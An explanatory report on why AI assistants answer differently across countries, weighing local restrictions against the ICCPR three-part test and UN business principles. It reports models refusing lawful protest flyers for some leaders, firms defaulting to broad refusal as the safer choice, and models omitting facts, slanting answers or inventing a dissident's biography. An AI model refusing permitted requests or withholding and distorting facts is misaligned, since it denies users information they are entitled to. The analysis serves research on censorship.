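# When AI assistants follow local norms: human rights standards for country-specific restrictions

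## How an AI assistant comes to answer differently from country to country

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and draft text on request. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more text. Companies offer the same assistants in many countries with different laws on what people may say about monarchs, religion, elections or history, and increasingly adjust the assistants for particular places. An adjustment can be harmless, such as using a local dialect, but it can also deny users information or help with criticising a government. People disagree about when that is defensible.

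*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, an independent panel that rules on disputed content at Meta, tested ten commercial models in March 2026. Researchers asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a head of state, changing the country and leader each time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the flyer in all five attempts for Donald Trump and for King Charles III. It refused in all five attempts for Xi Jinping, for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and for King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Every request was in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where such flyers are lawful, so the answers changed with the country and leader named in the request.

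The user's location can matter too. OpenAI plans to keep its global version of ChatGPT available in the United Arab Emirates but to tailor it, with a notice to the user, where Emirati law prohibits certain content (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Under such an arrangement, a user in Abu Dhabi could get a legal notice in response to a request for a flyer that ChatGPT would write for a user in Brisbane.

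The language of a question can also affect the answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and found more refusals in Chinese than in English. The script may matter too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters, which are used on the mainland, but not when asked in traditional characters.

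### Where a difference can enter

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The training text comes largely from the web, and governments put a good deal of it there. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched the Chinese part of an open training collection for long passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is only 1.64% of the collection but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove them just by excluding official sources.

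The team then gave extra training to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This shows that the mechanism works in a small model. Companies keep their training data secret, so it is harder to tell how much state media contributes to any commercial assistant. The commercial models the team tested also gave more positive answers about Chinese institutions in Chinese than in English, which could happen without any company intending it. Censorship can also affect models by removing text they would otherwise learn from. Pan and Xu point out that after decades of deletion, Chinese web text contains very little about protests and other collective action.

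The next stage is post-training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rate its responses, and adjust its weights towards the responses those people prefer. The model acquires much of its manner at this stage, as well as its habits of refusing requests. This is the natural stage for building a national version, because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets in this way, by fine-tuning the existing model.

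The remaining layers surround the finished model. One is the system instruction, which is text that the operator places before the user's message. An operator could write a different one for each country. Such instructions have limits, though. The Oversight Board's researchers told every model to "follow the user's instructions exactly" and still received the refusals described above.

Another layer consists of filters, separate programs that check the request or the answer and block or replace it. Noels and colleagues try to infer from the wording of a refusal which layer produced it. They assume, reasonably, that an error message, or the same canned sentence in reply to quite different questions, suggests a filter, while refusals that vary in their wording suggest the training of the model itself. The Oversight Board could directly rule out the optional content filters of the two cloud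 services through which it reached the models, because it had switched them off.

Finally, a company can withhold its service from a location, or a government can block the service. Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely, according to the October 2025 *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics.

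### What stays in one country and what travels

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, distinguish limits in a model's weights from limits in the "serving stack", the software that a provider runs around the model. System instructions, filters and location blocks are part of the serving stack. They bind only that provider's own service, and the company can keep them to one country by applying them only to users there. Any limits that training data and post-training leave in the weights go with every copy of the model and into every product built on a copy.

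A company can avoid this by post-training a separate version and serving it to only one customer or country. That works as long as the company keeps the weights private. Restricting answers by language works less well, since a restriction that appears only in Chinese will also affect Chinese speakers in Canada.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has restrictions both in its official app and in the weights themselves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on the company's servers monitor conversations in the app and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who runs the downloaded weights avoids those filters but still encounters the refusals that the model learned in training. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, which means they were trained on its outputs.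 *R1dacted* (2025) reports that these models also produced refusals in a test of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Independent groups have edited R1 to answer political questions without retraining it from scratch, and with little loss of its other abilities.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison with closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, because they never see the weights without the surrounding software. Only the company knows whether a given restriction could be confined to one country. The layer where a restriction is applied also affects how easily anyone can correct a mistake. The Global Network Initiative warns governments that conditions on what goes into a model are likely to have disproportionate effects, and that retraining makes the harm difficult to undo. It says governments can draw limits on outputs more narrowly.

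### Who wants the restriction

The clearest reason an assistant answers differently in one country is a published law. According to Pan and Xu's summary, China's 2023 Interim Measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services with "the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing process.

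A formal order, unlike a law, is addressed to particular companies. China's internet regulator says it required companies to change their systems during an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025. The developer Baichuan stopped using questionable sources of training data, and the company 360 improved its filters for politically sensitive content.

Officials can also press a company without ordering anything. The Global Network Initiative cites a Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission took a step between pressure and rule-making when it sought comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The proposal is not binding, but a cautious company may adjust before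 it becomes final.

Sometimes a customer asks for the restriction. Alongside the global ChatGPT, OpenAI has been working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the UAE government. One person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hopes this version will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Private customers may want restrictions too. A bank, for example, may want its customer-service chatbot to avoid politics.

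A company may also restrict answers out of caution, even when nobody has asked it to. Liu and colleagues explain that if the authorities punish a firm for allowing too much but never for refusing too much, broad refusal is safer for the firm. Carelessness can have the same effect. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the Board's results.

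An answer usually doesn't reveal why an assistant refused a request. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer about the King of Thailand, its reply mentioned the laws against insulting the monarchy. But the explanations models generate for their refusals are unreliable. The Board's researchers saw refusals that cited a general rule against criticising world leaders, from models that then produced the flyer for a different leader. The Thai refusal might reflect a legal decision by Google, a tendency towards caution from post-training, or training on the many web pages that mention the Thai king and prison sentences together, in which case nobody at Google chose the restriction.

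The Global Network Initiative sorts the government's part in this into five types of intervention:

| Type | What it covers | Example from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China's Interim Measures |
| "Soft" governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore's voluntary AI testing tools |
| Investment | Public money, or private money that the state steers | India's funding of translation tools for local languages |
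| Procurement and usage | Conditions on what the state buys, and its own use of AI | A 2025 US order limiting federal contracts to AI free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Diffuse and informal interventions | General policies that affect AI indirectly, and less visible pressure on companies | The threatened investigation in Missouri |

The brief applies each type to three stages: infrastructure (chips, data centres, data), development and deployment. Laws and formal orders both count as hard governance. Commissioning a government chatbot counts as procurement, and the purchase contract can shape the chatbot's political answers without any public rule. The scheme does not cover private customers or a company's own caution. The types do not distinguish interventions that are good for users from those that are bad, and the brief gives examples of binding laws that protect rights and of others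 that mandate censorship.

### What the user gets

An adaptation is a change for local use that withholds nothing from the user. A local restriction is a limit on what the assistant will say or do that is tied to one country's law, government or customs. Restrictions take several forms, some much easier to notice than others.

| Form | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | A pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia follows the local curriculum | OpenAI |
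| Refusal: openly declining | Gemini 3 Pro replies that it cannot produce content critical of the King of Thailand | Oversight Board |
| Deflection: avoiding the request without saying so | A user asks for a satirical limerick about a leader and gets one with no criticism in it | Oversight Board |
| Omission: leaving out a material fact | An answer about internet censorship in China never mentions the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign sites | Pan and Xu |
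| Slanted content: framing that favours one side | After extra training on state-scripted news, a model denies that China is an autocracy and cites the "people's democracy" | Waight and colleagues |
| Required content: material that a law or customer insists on | Rules in the EU, China and India call for a watermark on AI-generated content | Global Network Initiative |

One product can contain both adaptation and restriction. The version for the UAE government is to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, which withholds no information, but it may also restrict content. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it may change language or tone for a country but commits to not changing the substance or balance of facts. Among requirements to include content, a watermark withholds nothing, while a duty to uphold official values could determine what an answer leaves out.

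Users who are refused an answer know they didn't get one and can look elsewhere. Omissions are harder to establish, even for researchers, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would have contained. Noels and colleagues count an omission when a model leaves out something that enough other models mention, such as an accusation against a politician. This method misses anything that all the models leave out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few outright refusals by DeepSeek but frequent gaps between its written reasoning and its final answers, most of all on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or contained mobilising language.

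Plain falsehoods are even harder to classify. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count such an answer as a sign of censorship because it keeps the truth from the user. Noels and colleagues exclude invented answers from their count of refusals because they consider a provider unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Both may be right about this case if the model invented a biography because censors had removed the real one from its training text.

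Not every slant is a restriction. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They found that how favourable the descriptions were varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt, and also among American models. A difference in tone between countries is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone has restricted the answers.

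### The question and four positions on it

A local restriction becomes suppression when it lacks adequate justification. People disagree about what counts as adequate, and in particular about whether international human rights law, which was written for states, can be used to distinguish defensible restrictions from suppression when a private company's assistant withholds information.

Supporters of the human rights position hold that a restriction is defensible only if it has a clear legal basis, serves an aim listed in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. They also hold that companies should respect this three-part test wherever they operate. Supporters of following local law argue that a company should obey the laws of the countries it serves and fit its product to their values, because it has no mandate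 to overrule either. Cultural relativists hold that moral standards are valid only relative to a culture, or at least that outsiders should not impose theirs. Defenders of state sovereignty hold that each state has the final say over what people may say and companies may offer on its territory.

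## The human rights position: the three-part test

The human rights position is based on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty of 1966. Paragraph 1 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. Paragraph 2 gives everyone a right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", in any medium and "regardless of frontiers". Paragraph 3 lets states restrict the freedom in paragraph 2, but only on conditions known as the three-part test. *The Right to Freedom of Expression Under International Law*, by Media Defence, divides the article into three linked rights: holding opinions, seeking and receiving information, and imparting it.

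Restrictions on AI assistants mainly affect the right to seek and receive information, because a user who runs into one is usually asking for information. This right applies "regardless of frontiers", so information from abroad is protected too. A government that restricts a foreign company's assistant therefore has to justify this just as it would justify a restriction on a local newspaper.

Most of the detail comes from *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor how states carry out the treaty. A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of the treaty. Coliver, in *Article 19*, a commentary for the Open Society Justice Initiative, expected courts to give the comment strong weight and thought it would matter especially in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional human rights bodies to rule on cases.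 The comment predates today's AI assistants, so applying it to them requires some argument. Some states also never joined the treaty.

### Freedom of opinion

The three-part test applies only to expression. The Committee accepts no restriction on opinion, even in a national emergency. It counts arresting or harassing people for their opinions as a violation, and it prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding an opinion or giving one up.

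An assistant that refuses to draft a flyer does not interfere with the user's opinions. A slanted answer, like those Waight and colleagues got from a model trained on state-scripted news, is harder to classify, because a government could use such answers to shift its citizens' views. Whether that interferes with opinion or is only propaganda matters because no aim can justify interference with opinion, so the question of necessity would never arise. The Committee uses the word "coerce", which suggests that interference requires more than persuasion.

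### The three conditions

The Committee treats restrictions on free expression as exceptions, so the state has to justify each one by showing that it meets all three conditions.

Legality requires a law that the public can read and that is precise enough for people to know how to comply. The law must also guide the officials who apply it and may not give them unlimited discretion. Traditional, religious or other customary law does not qualify. A statute can also fail, for instance if it discriminates or imposes corporal punishment.

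Some local restrictions fail this condition, whatever their purpose. When an official privately pressures a company, or a government client writes a political line into a purchase contract, there is no public rule from which users could find out what they may not learn. A company that blocks a topic only because discussing it goes against local custom also has no law to cite. Published rules can also fail if they are too vague. A developer with only China's phrase "core socialist values" as guidance could not tell which answers it rules out.

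The restriction must also serve one of these aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. States cannot add to this list, and the Committee reads several of its entries narrowly. A state may protect voters from intimidation, but it may not suppress calls to boycott an election in which voting is optional. South Korea could not use national security to justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute. A state can never use paragraph 3 to silence people who advocate multi-party democracy or human rights.

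Protecting the nation's image, which China's rules for generative AI also cover, is not on the list. But a government can usually describe its aim as protecting public order or national security, so the list probably stops few restrictions by itself. Most difficult cases depend on whether the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

To meet that last condition, a state must identify a specific threat and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The restriction must be able to avert the threat, be the least intrusive means of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. These limits bind the officials and courts who apply the law as well as the legislators who write it. The Committee judges necessity for itself and does not give national authorities the latitude that some courts call a margin of appreciation.

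Some restrictions pass the test. After a teacher published material hostile to a religious community, the Committee accepted Canada's decision to move the teacher to a non-teaching job to protect children of that faith. The Committee also thinks a state may legitimately restrict political polling just before an election.

For websites, search engines and similar services, the Committee generally expects restrictions to target specific content, and it considers generic bans on sites and systems incompatible with the Covenant. By the same reasoning, a rule against one kind of dangerous answer is much more likely to pass the three-part test than a rule that makes an assistant refuse all political questions. The means of dissemination also matters. An answer that one user reads in private would usually threaten public order less than a broadcast.

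### When states must prohibit speech

The human rights position accepts some bans. Article 20(2) of the Covenant obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Such a ban must still pass the three-part test.

Experts from several regions adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in October 2012 to help courts recognise incitement. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) organised their meetings and included the plan in its *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). The plan proposes six factors for deciding whether expression is serious enough to be a crime. The experts did not discuss AI assistants, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

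| Factor | What a court considers | Applied to an assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | The same text may be dangerous in one country and harmless in another |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | A model holds no office, but the user who publishes its text may |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | The user's request is better evidence than anything about the model |
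| Content and form | How direct and provocative the expression is, its style and its arguments | Much the same as for human writing |
| Extent | Reach, frequency, and whether the expression is public | One answer reaches one person until that person shares it |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether there was a reasonable probability of action against the group | Depends largely on what the user does with the text |

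Context matters most for country-specific restrictions. A text that is merely unpleasant in a calm country could set off attacks in a country where an election has just led to ethnic violence. An assistant could therefore refuse a request in one country and fulfil it in another under the same standard, provided the reason for the difference is a danger to people. OHCHR distinguishes protecting people from protecting religions or institutions from criticism, which is not a proper purpose of laws restricting speech.

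A company should still be wary of any law that a government describes as a ban on incitement. The experts at Rabat found a pervasive pattern in which authorities leave real incitement unprosecuted and use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. They also noted that some political actors exploit ideas of national unity for electoral purposes.

The six factors set a threshold for criminal punishment. The plan also recognises expression that might justify a civil suit, and expression that deserves no legal sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance. Much of what a cautious company wants its assistant to avoid probably belongs in that last group, where a state has no grounds to demand a restriction.

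### Ballantyne v. Canada

Gordon McIntyre ran a funeral home in a Quebec town where about 5,600 of the 15,600 inhabitants spoke English. In July 1988 the province's language authority told him that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the Charter of the French Language, and he took it down. John Ballantyne and Elizabeth Davidson, who sold paintings and clothes to mostly English-speaking customers, were subject to the same rule. That December the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the requirement that commercial signs be only in French. A week later Quebec passed Bill 178, which kept the requirement for outdoor signs and used a constitutional override to shield it from challenges based on freedom of expression. All three complained under the Covenant, and the UN Human Rights Committee decided their complaints in *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), usually known as Ballantyne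 v. Canada.

Quebec had a serious cultural argument. English dominates North America, and French speakers had sought protection for their language since 1763. The government argued that the language people see in advertising shapes which language they later use. It had limited the rule to public signs and commercial advertising, where it thought the symbolic value of French was greatest. It also argued that Article 19 did not cover advertising, and that if it did, the government needed "a large measure of discretion".

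The Committee disagreed about advertising, holding that paragraph 2 covers every kind of idea and information that people can pass on, including commercial messages. It also denied that some kinds of expression can face broader restrictions than others. That second position is a little hard to reconcile with its later General Comment, which places a particularly high value on debate about public figures.

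Bill 178 easily met the legality condition, since it was an enacted law with clear terms. Its aim was more doubtful. The only "rights of others" the Committee could identify were those of French speakers, as a minority within Canada, to use their own language under Article 27 of the Covenant. Other people's English signs endangered neither that right nor public order. The Committee noted that Canada had not tried to defend the law on these grounds.

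The Committee then found the ban unnecessary, because Quebec could have protected French while leaving traders free to use English, for example by requiring signs in both languages. It found a violation of Article 19 and called on Canada to amend the law. A restriction can violate freedom of expression even if it treats everyone alike. The Committee found no discrimination in this case, because the ban also stopped French speakers from advertising in English.

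One dissenting member, Birame Ndiaye, thought that protecting French was exactly what Article 27 was for, and that Article 19(3) allowed a restriction on expression for that purpose. He complained that the majority had treated Canada's language problem as nonexistent or unimportant. He had a point, because the majority said very little about necessity. They did not examine whether bilingual signs would protect French as well as French-only signs, and Quebec's theory about what people see in the street suggests that they would not. Whether the ban was necessary depends largely on how one describes its aim. Bilingual signs may be enough if the aim is to keep people able to use French. But if the aim is to make the streets look French, only a ban can achieve it, and the dispute is then about whether that aim is legitimate.

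The bilingual alternative applies fairly directly to AI assistants. A government worried about its language could require an assistant to offer every answer in that language. One worried about foreign accounts of its history could ask for the local account to appear alongside them. Under the Committee's reasoning, either government would struggle to justify a rule that withheld the other material from users altogether.

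### Whether the test covers machine output

An assistant's answer has no obvious human speaker, and a language model has no human rights. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, addresses this by starting from the user's rights. Aswad argues that individuals' right to seek and receive information of any kind covers the output of generative AI, and that their right to impart information also protects the output if they share it as part of their own speech. A user exercises the first right by asking an assistant for a protest flyer and the second by handing it out. A government that restricts either right has to satisfy the three-part test, whoever counts as the flyer's author.

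This fits the text of Article 19 well. In its General Comment, the Committee says that the right includes receiving communications and covers electronic and internet-based expression. At a symposium summarised by The Future of Free Speech (2023), the free speech scholar Joan Barata called the question unexplored but thought that Article 19 most likely protects AI-generated content, because the article covers information regardless of how it was created.

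The main argument on the other side comes from American constitutional law. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that none of the possible speakers qualifies. The AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developers did not design it to convey any particular message and cannot predict most of what it will produce. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak their children's words. Users are not the speakers either, because they ask for something they have not already thought of. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the output cannot be the company's speech if it is not the speech of any of those people.

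Several American scholars disagree. Cass Sunstein, for example, treats AI output as the user's speech, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) describes the question as unsettled in US law. But even if Salib is right about speakers, the argument does not remove the listener's interest. Salib explicitly says that people can benefit from hearing speech whose source has no rights of its own, and that the First Amendment protects their interest in hearing it.

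The strength of that protection is still disputed. Salib argues that US courts should examine restrictions on listening more leniently than restrictions on speaking. Salib wants this result because laws against AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks have to limit what models produce, and the strictest constitutional tests might defeat them. Article 19 makes no such distinction and applies the same three conditions to seeking, receiving and imparting information. Safety laws could still meet those conditions. A narrow ban on instructions for making a pandemic virus would serve public health and national security, and a state could readily explain the threat. A ban on criticising the government would be much harder to defend, even as an AI safety measure.

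European scholars have paid this question less attention. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, points out that speech can be protected without a human speaker, even though copyright law requires a human author. The European Convention on Human Rights gives freedom of expression to "everyone", and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to media companies as well as individuals. Bassini also recommends considering the listener's perspective. In Bassini's view, distrust of government control, a traditional reason for protecting speech, applies equally to human and artificial sources.

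The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. The Council is the intergovernmental organisation behind the European Convention, whose Article 10 has a test much like that of the ICCPR. The note acknowledges that the European Court has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that people still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. It suggests four things to consider:

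- whether a person directed the output or the system produced it more or less autonomously
- how the developers designed the system, and why
- the substance of what the human expression conveys, given that the output draws on the prompt and on earlier human writing
- how closely the output reflects what the user intended

These criteria mostly concern whether the output counts as the user's own expression. A flyer written from a user's detailed request would meet them more easily than an answer to a one-line question. The criteria matter much less to Aswad's argument about the right to receive information, which does not depend on who produced the answer.

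The Council of Europe warns that badly designed or disproportionate filters can amount to censorship. It considers harm especially likely when filtering is automatic, lacks human oversight and misses cultural context, as with satire. It also recognises that too little moderation can let hate speech spread. Its remedies for companies include transparency, independent review and safeguards against over-compliance (restricting more than the law requires). For governments, it recommends independent bodies that would continually test AI systems and publish their findings.

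The note also treats the risk to opinion as more serious than the wording of the General Comment suggests. It cites large experiments in which conversational systems shifted people's political views, sometimes without their knowing. The Council of Europe regards this as a threat to the freedom to form and hold opinions, but accepts that such influence may be either permissible persuasion or unacceptable manipulation. It does not say exactly where the line between them falls, so it is unclear when the absolute protection of opinion would apply to a government-ordered slant.

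The right to receive information bars a state from interfering when a company is willing to answer a user, but it less clearly entitles the user to an answer from an unwilling company. Aswad argues that companies offering general-purpose AI should also respect freedom of expression, but bases this on separate standards of corporate responsibility.

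## Why companies are asked to apply a test written for states

The ICCPR binds the states that joined it, and companies cannot join. The case for holding companies to its standards rests mainly on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles with an official commentary. As Benesch (2020) recounts in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, transnational companies had become notorious for violating rights, and the UN commissioned a stronger proposal that would have required companies to comply with human rights obligations, but never adopted it. The Secretary-General instead appointed a professor, John Ruggie, who produced the Guiding Principles after six years of discussions. The Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of states, endorsed them unanimously in June 2011.

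The Guiding Principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to a remedy through courts, other public bodies, and companies' own complaint procedures.

The difference between a duty and a responsibility is legal. States' duties come from the treaties they have joined. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and a company's legal liability still depends largely on national law. Ignoring the Principles may damage a company's reputation, but it is not in itself illegal.

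Restrictions on political speech fit this scheme awkwardly. The first part relies on the state to protect people's rights, but when a government orders an assistant to say nothing about a protest, the government is the source of the harm. The courts that should provide a remedy may answer to the same government. Protection therefore depends mostly on the company's responsibility, which applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations.

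### What the Guiding Principles expect of a company

Under Principle 11, companies should, wherever they operate, avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm in which they are involved. Good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so giving schools free access to an assistant in one country would not excuse censoring its answers in another. Under Principle 12, the rights companies should respect include, at a minimum, those in the ICCPR, which makes its Article 19 relevant to them.

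Principle 13 distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship, including one with a state. The appropriate response depends on which applies. The responses in this table come from Principles 19 and 22, but the examples are extrapolations because the commentary predates AI assistants.

| Involvement | Example with an AI assistant | What the company should do | Remedy for those harmed |
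|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A company decides by itself to make its assistant refuse all criticism of a foreign king | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributing | A government orders a company to block answers about a protest, and the company builds the filter | Stop its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
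| Directly linked | A business customer licenses the model and instructs it to hide news of a strike | Depends on its leverage, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights | Not required, though the company may help |

A company has a reason to claim it is merely linked to a harm, because companies that are merely linked owe no remedy. But a company that post-trained a national version of its model to a government's specification would struggle to defend that claim.

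Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. A company with too little should try to gain more, for instance by acting with others. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how leaving would affect people's rights. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

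Principle 17 describes human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses its effects on rights, acts on the findings, tracks the results and tells the public what it has done. The process has to cover risks to other people as well as to the company. An ordinary legal review of a launch in Thailand would list the penalties the company might face for insulting the king. Due diligence would also cover what Thai journalists and students could no longer find out. The United Nations commentary recommends starting early, because contract terms can already increase or reduce the risk. It also recommends consulting the people affected or, where this is impossible, independent experts such as human rights defenders.

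Principle 23 tells companies to comply with all applicable laws and to "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights" when local law conflicts with them. If local conditions make full respect for those rights impossible, a company should respect them as far as the circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts. Both sides of the argument about local law can quote this principle, because it doesn't tell companies to break the law but still expects them to look for ways to protect rights when they receive a legal order. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists responses that range from complying in a different way to leaving the country.

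Companies should also set up complaint procedures that people know about, trust and can use. This is difficult when an assistant deflects questions or omits information, because users who don't know that it withheld something have no reason to complain.

### From respecting rights to applying the test

The Guiding Principles never mention the three-part test. Kaye (2018) connected the two in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, submitted to the Human Rights Council while he was the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. Kaye argued that internet companies were enforcing a kind of "platform law" that lacked clarity, consistency and remedies. National laws could not replace it because the companies wanted common rules for users worldwide. Kaye therefore proposed that companies write into their terms of service the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind states.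 He conceded that the Guiding Principles are not binding, but argued that companies with such an overwhelming role in public life should adopt them anyway.

Under Kaye's version of legality, a company's rules should be specific enough for users to predict what would break them, and the company should publish real cases and data on enforcement. Under necessity, it should explain when it uses milder measures, such as warnings, instead of removing content. It may take into account the size and function of its service. An AI company could use milder measures too, such as answering with added context or declining only part of a request and saying so. Kaye did not explain how the list of legitimate aims applies to a company, which is the hardest part of the test to adapt.

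The report also recommends that when a government makes a demand, a company insist on a written request that comes from a valid authority and cites a specific legal basis. The company should interpret the request narrowly and explore every legal way of challenging a problematic one. It should apply the same legal review when officials ask informally or invoke its own terms of service. Kaye also wanted companies to assess the human rights effects of any arrangement to offer a country-specific version of a platform. The main recommendation is that companies treat human rights law as the global standard for expression, "not the varying laws of States or their own private interests".

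Kaye was writing mainly about social media posts. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, extended the proposal to AI companies, while accepting that they aren't obliged to follow it. The proposal carries over fairly well, but some of its remedies don't. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but by the time an AI company corrects its assistant, the user who wanted a flyer may have missed the protest.

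### The Oversight Board and Black Pete

According to *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023), the Oversight Board has done more than any other body to put Kaye's proposal into practice. Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that Facebook would create the Board, which decides cases and can recommend changes to the company's rules. The Board issued its first decisions in January 2021 and has applied human rights law to its cases since that year.

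In April 2021, Facebook's Oversight Board decided a case about a video of two adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, the companion of Saint Nicholas in Dutch folklore. People have traditionally played the part in blackface, and many consider it racist. Facebook had banned blackface caricatures of Black people in August 2020 and deleted the video under that rule.

The rule does well on legality, at least in the sense a company can satisfy, because Facebook had announced it and named the content it forbade. Its most plausible aim is to protect the rights of others, specifically Black people's right to equal treatment. Necessity is harder to judge. The Board treated the case as depending on whether blackface causes "objective harm" or only "subjective offense". It relied on experts who had found that such images reinforce harmful stereotypes, can damage people's self-esteem and can contribute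 to intimidation, and it concluded that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities.

The Board also said that a state could not impose the same general ban through criminal or civil law, except in narrow circumstances. Dvoskin finds this perplexing, since Facebook apparently met its human rights responsibilities by adopting a rule that human rights law would forbid. A partial explanation is that deleting a post is milder than convicting someone, and the user can still publish the video elsewhere, so a ban that would be disproportionate for a state may be proportionate for a company. But that means companies apply the same three conditions with a lower threshold. By this reasoning, an AI company could make its assistant decline to mock any religion, even though a law requiring the same refusal would fail the test.

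### Judging a government's demand and judging a company's own rule

A company can use the test to decide whether a government's demand is legitimate or whether one of its own rules is. In the first use, a state imposes the restriction, and Article 19 binds that state directly if it has joined the ICCPR. The company only has to judge whether the state has justified the restriction. In the second use, the company itself restricts expression, so someone has to work out what each condition means for a private business. The Global Network Initiative recommends the first use for AI services, saying that a company that receives a government demand should assess its legality, legitimacy and necessity, interpret it narrowly, and challenge it if it is disproportionate.

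The two uses can be hard to separate. Benesch describes "shadow censorship", in which governments quietly press companies to remove content. The company may then present the removal as enforcement of its own rules. If companies face a lower threshold than states, a government could use a company's policy to impose a ban that it could not lawfully enact. Kaye's advice to send informal requests through legal review would help prevent this. However, outsiders often can't tell whether a restriction comes from the government or the company, as with Gemini's refusal to write a flyer about the King of Thailand.

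### Companies make no law

Article 19(3) allows only restrictions "provided by law", and some of the aims it permits, such as national security, are for governments to pursue. Benesch wants companies to comply with human rights law but accepts that parts of it cannot apply to them.

On legality, Benesch points out that the UN Human Rights Committee treats a norm as law if it is precise and accessible to the public. Company rules could qualify if companies published them in enough detail, including the contents of their moderator manuals. This argument is only partly convincing. Precise public rules tell users what is allowed, but Kaye notes that states must also adopt restrictions through regular legal processes, and a company has no legislature. AI companies have a further problem because a model can learn to refuse kinds of requests that no written rule covers.

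Benesch then goes through the five legitimate aims:

| Aim | Whether a company may restrict content for this aim, according to Benesch |
|---|---|
| National security | No, because this would intrude on a state's sovereignty; the company should comply with a state's legitimate orders |
| Public order | Only to prevent severe disruption, such as mass violence |
| Public health | Yes, since both disease and disinformation cross borders |
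| Public morals | Yes, and it may adjust its rules to local norms within the limits of human rights law |
| Rights and reputations of others | Yes, but someone needs to define this aim more narrowly, because it could cover almost anything |

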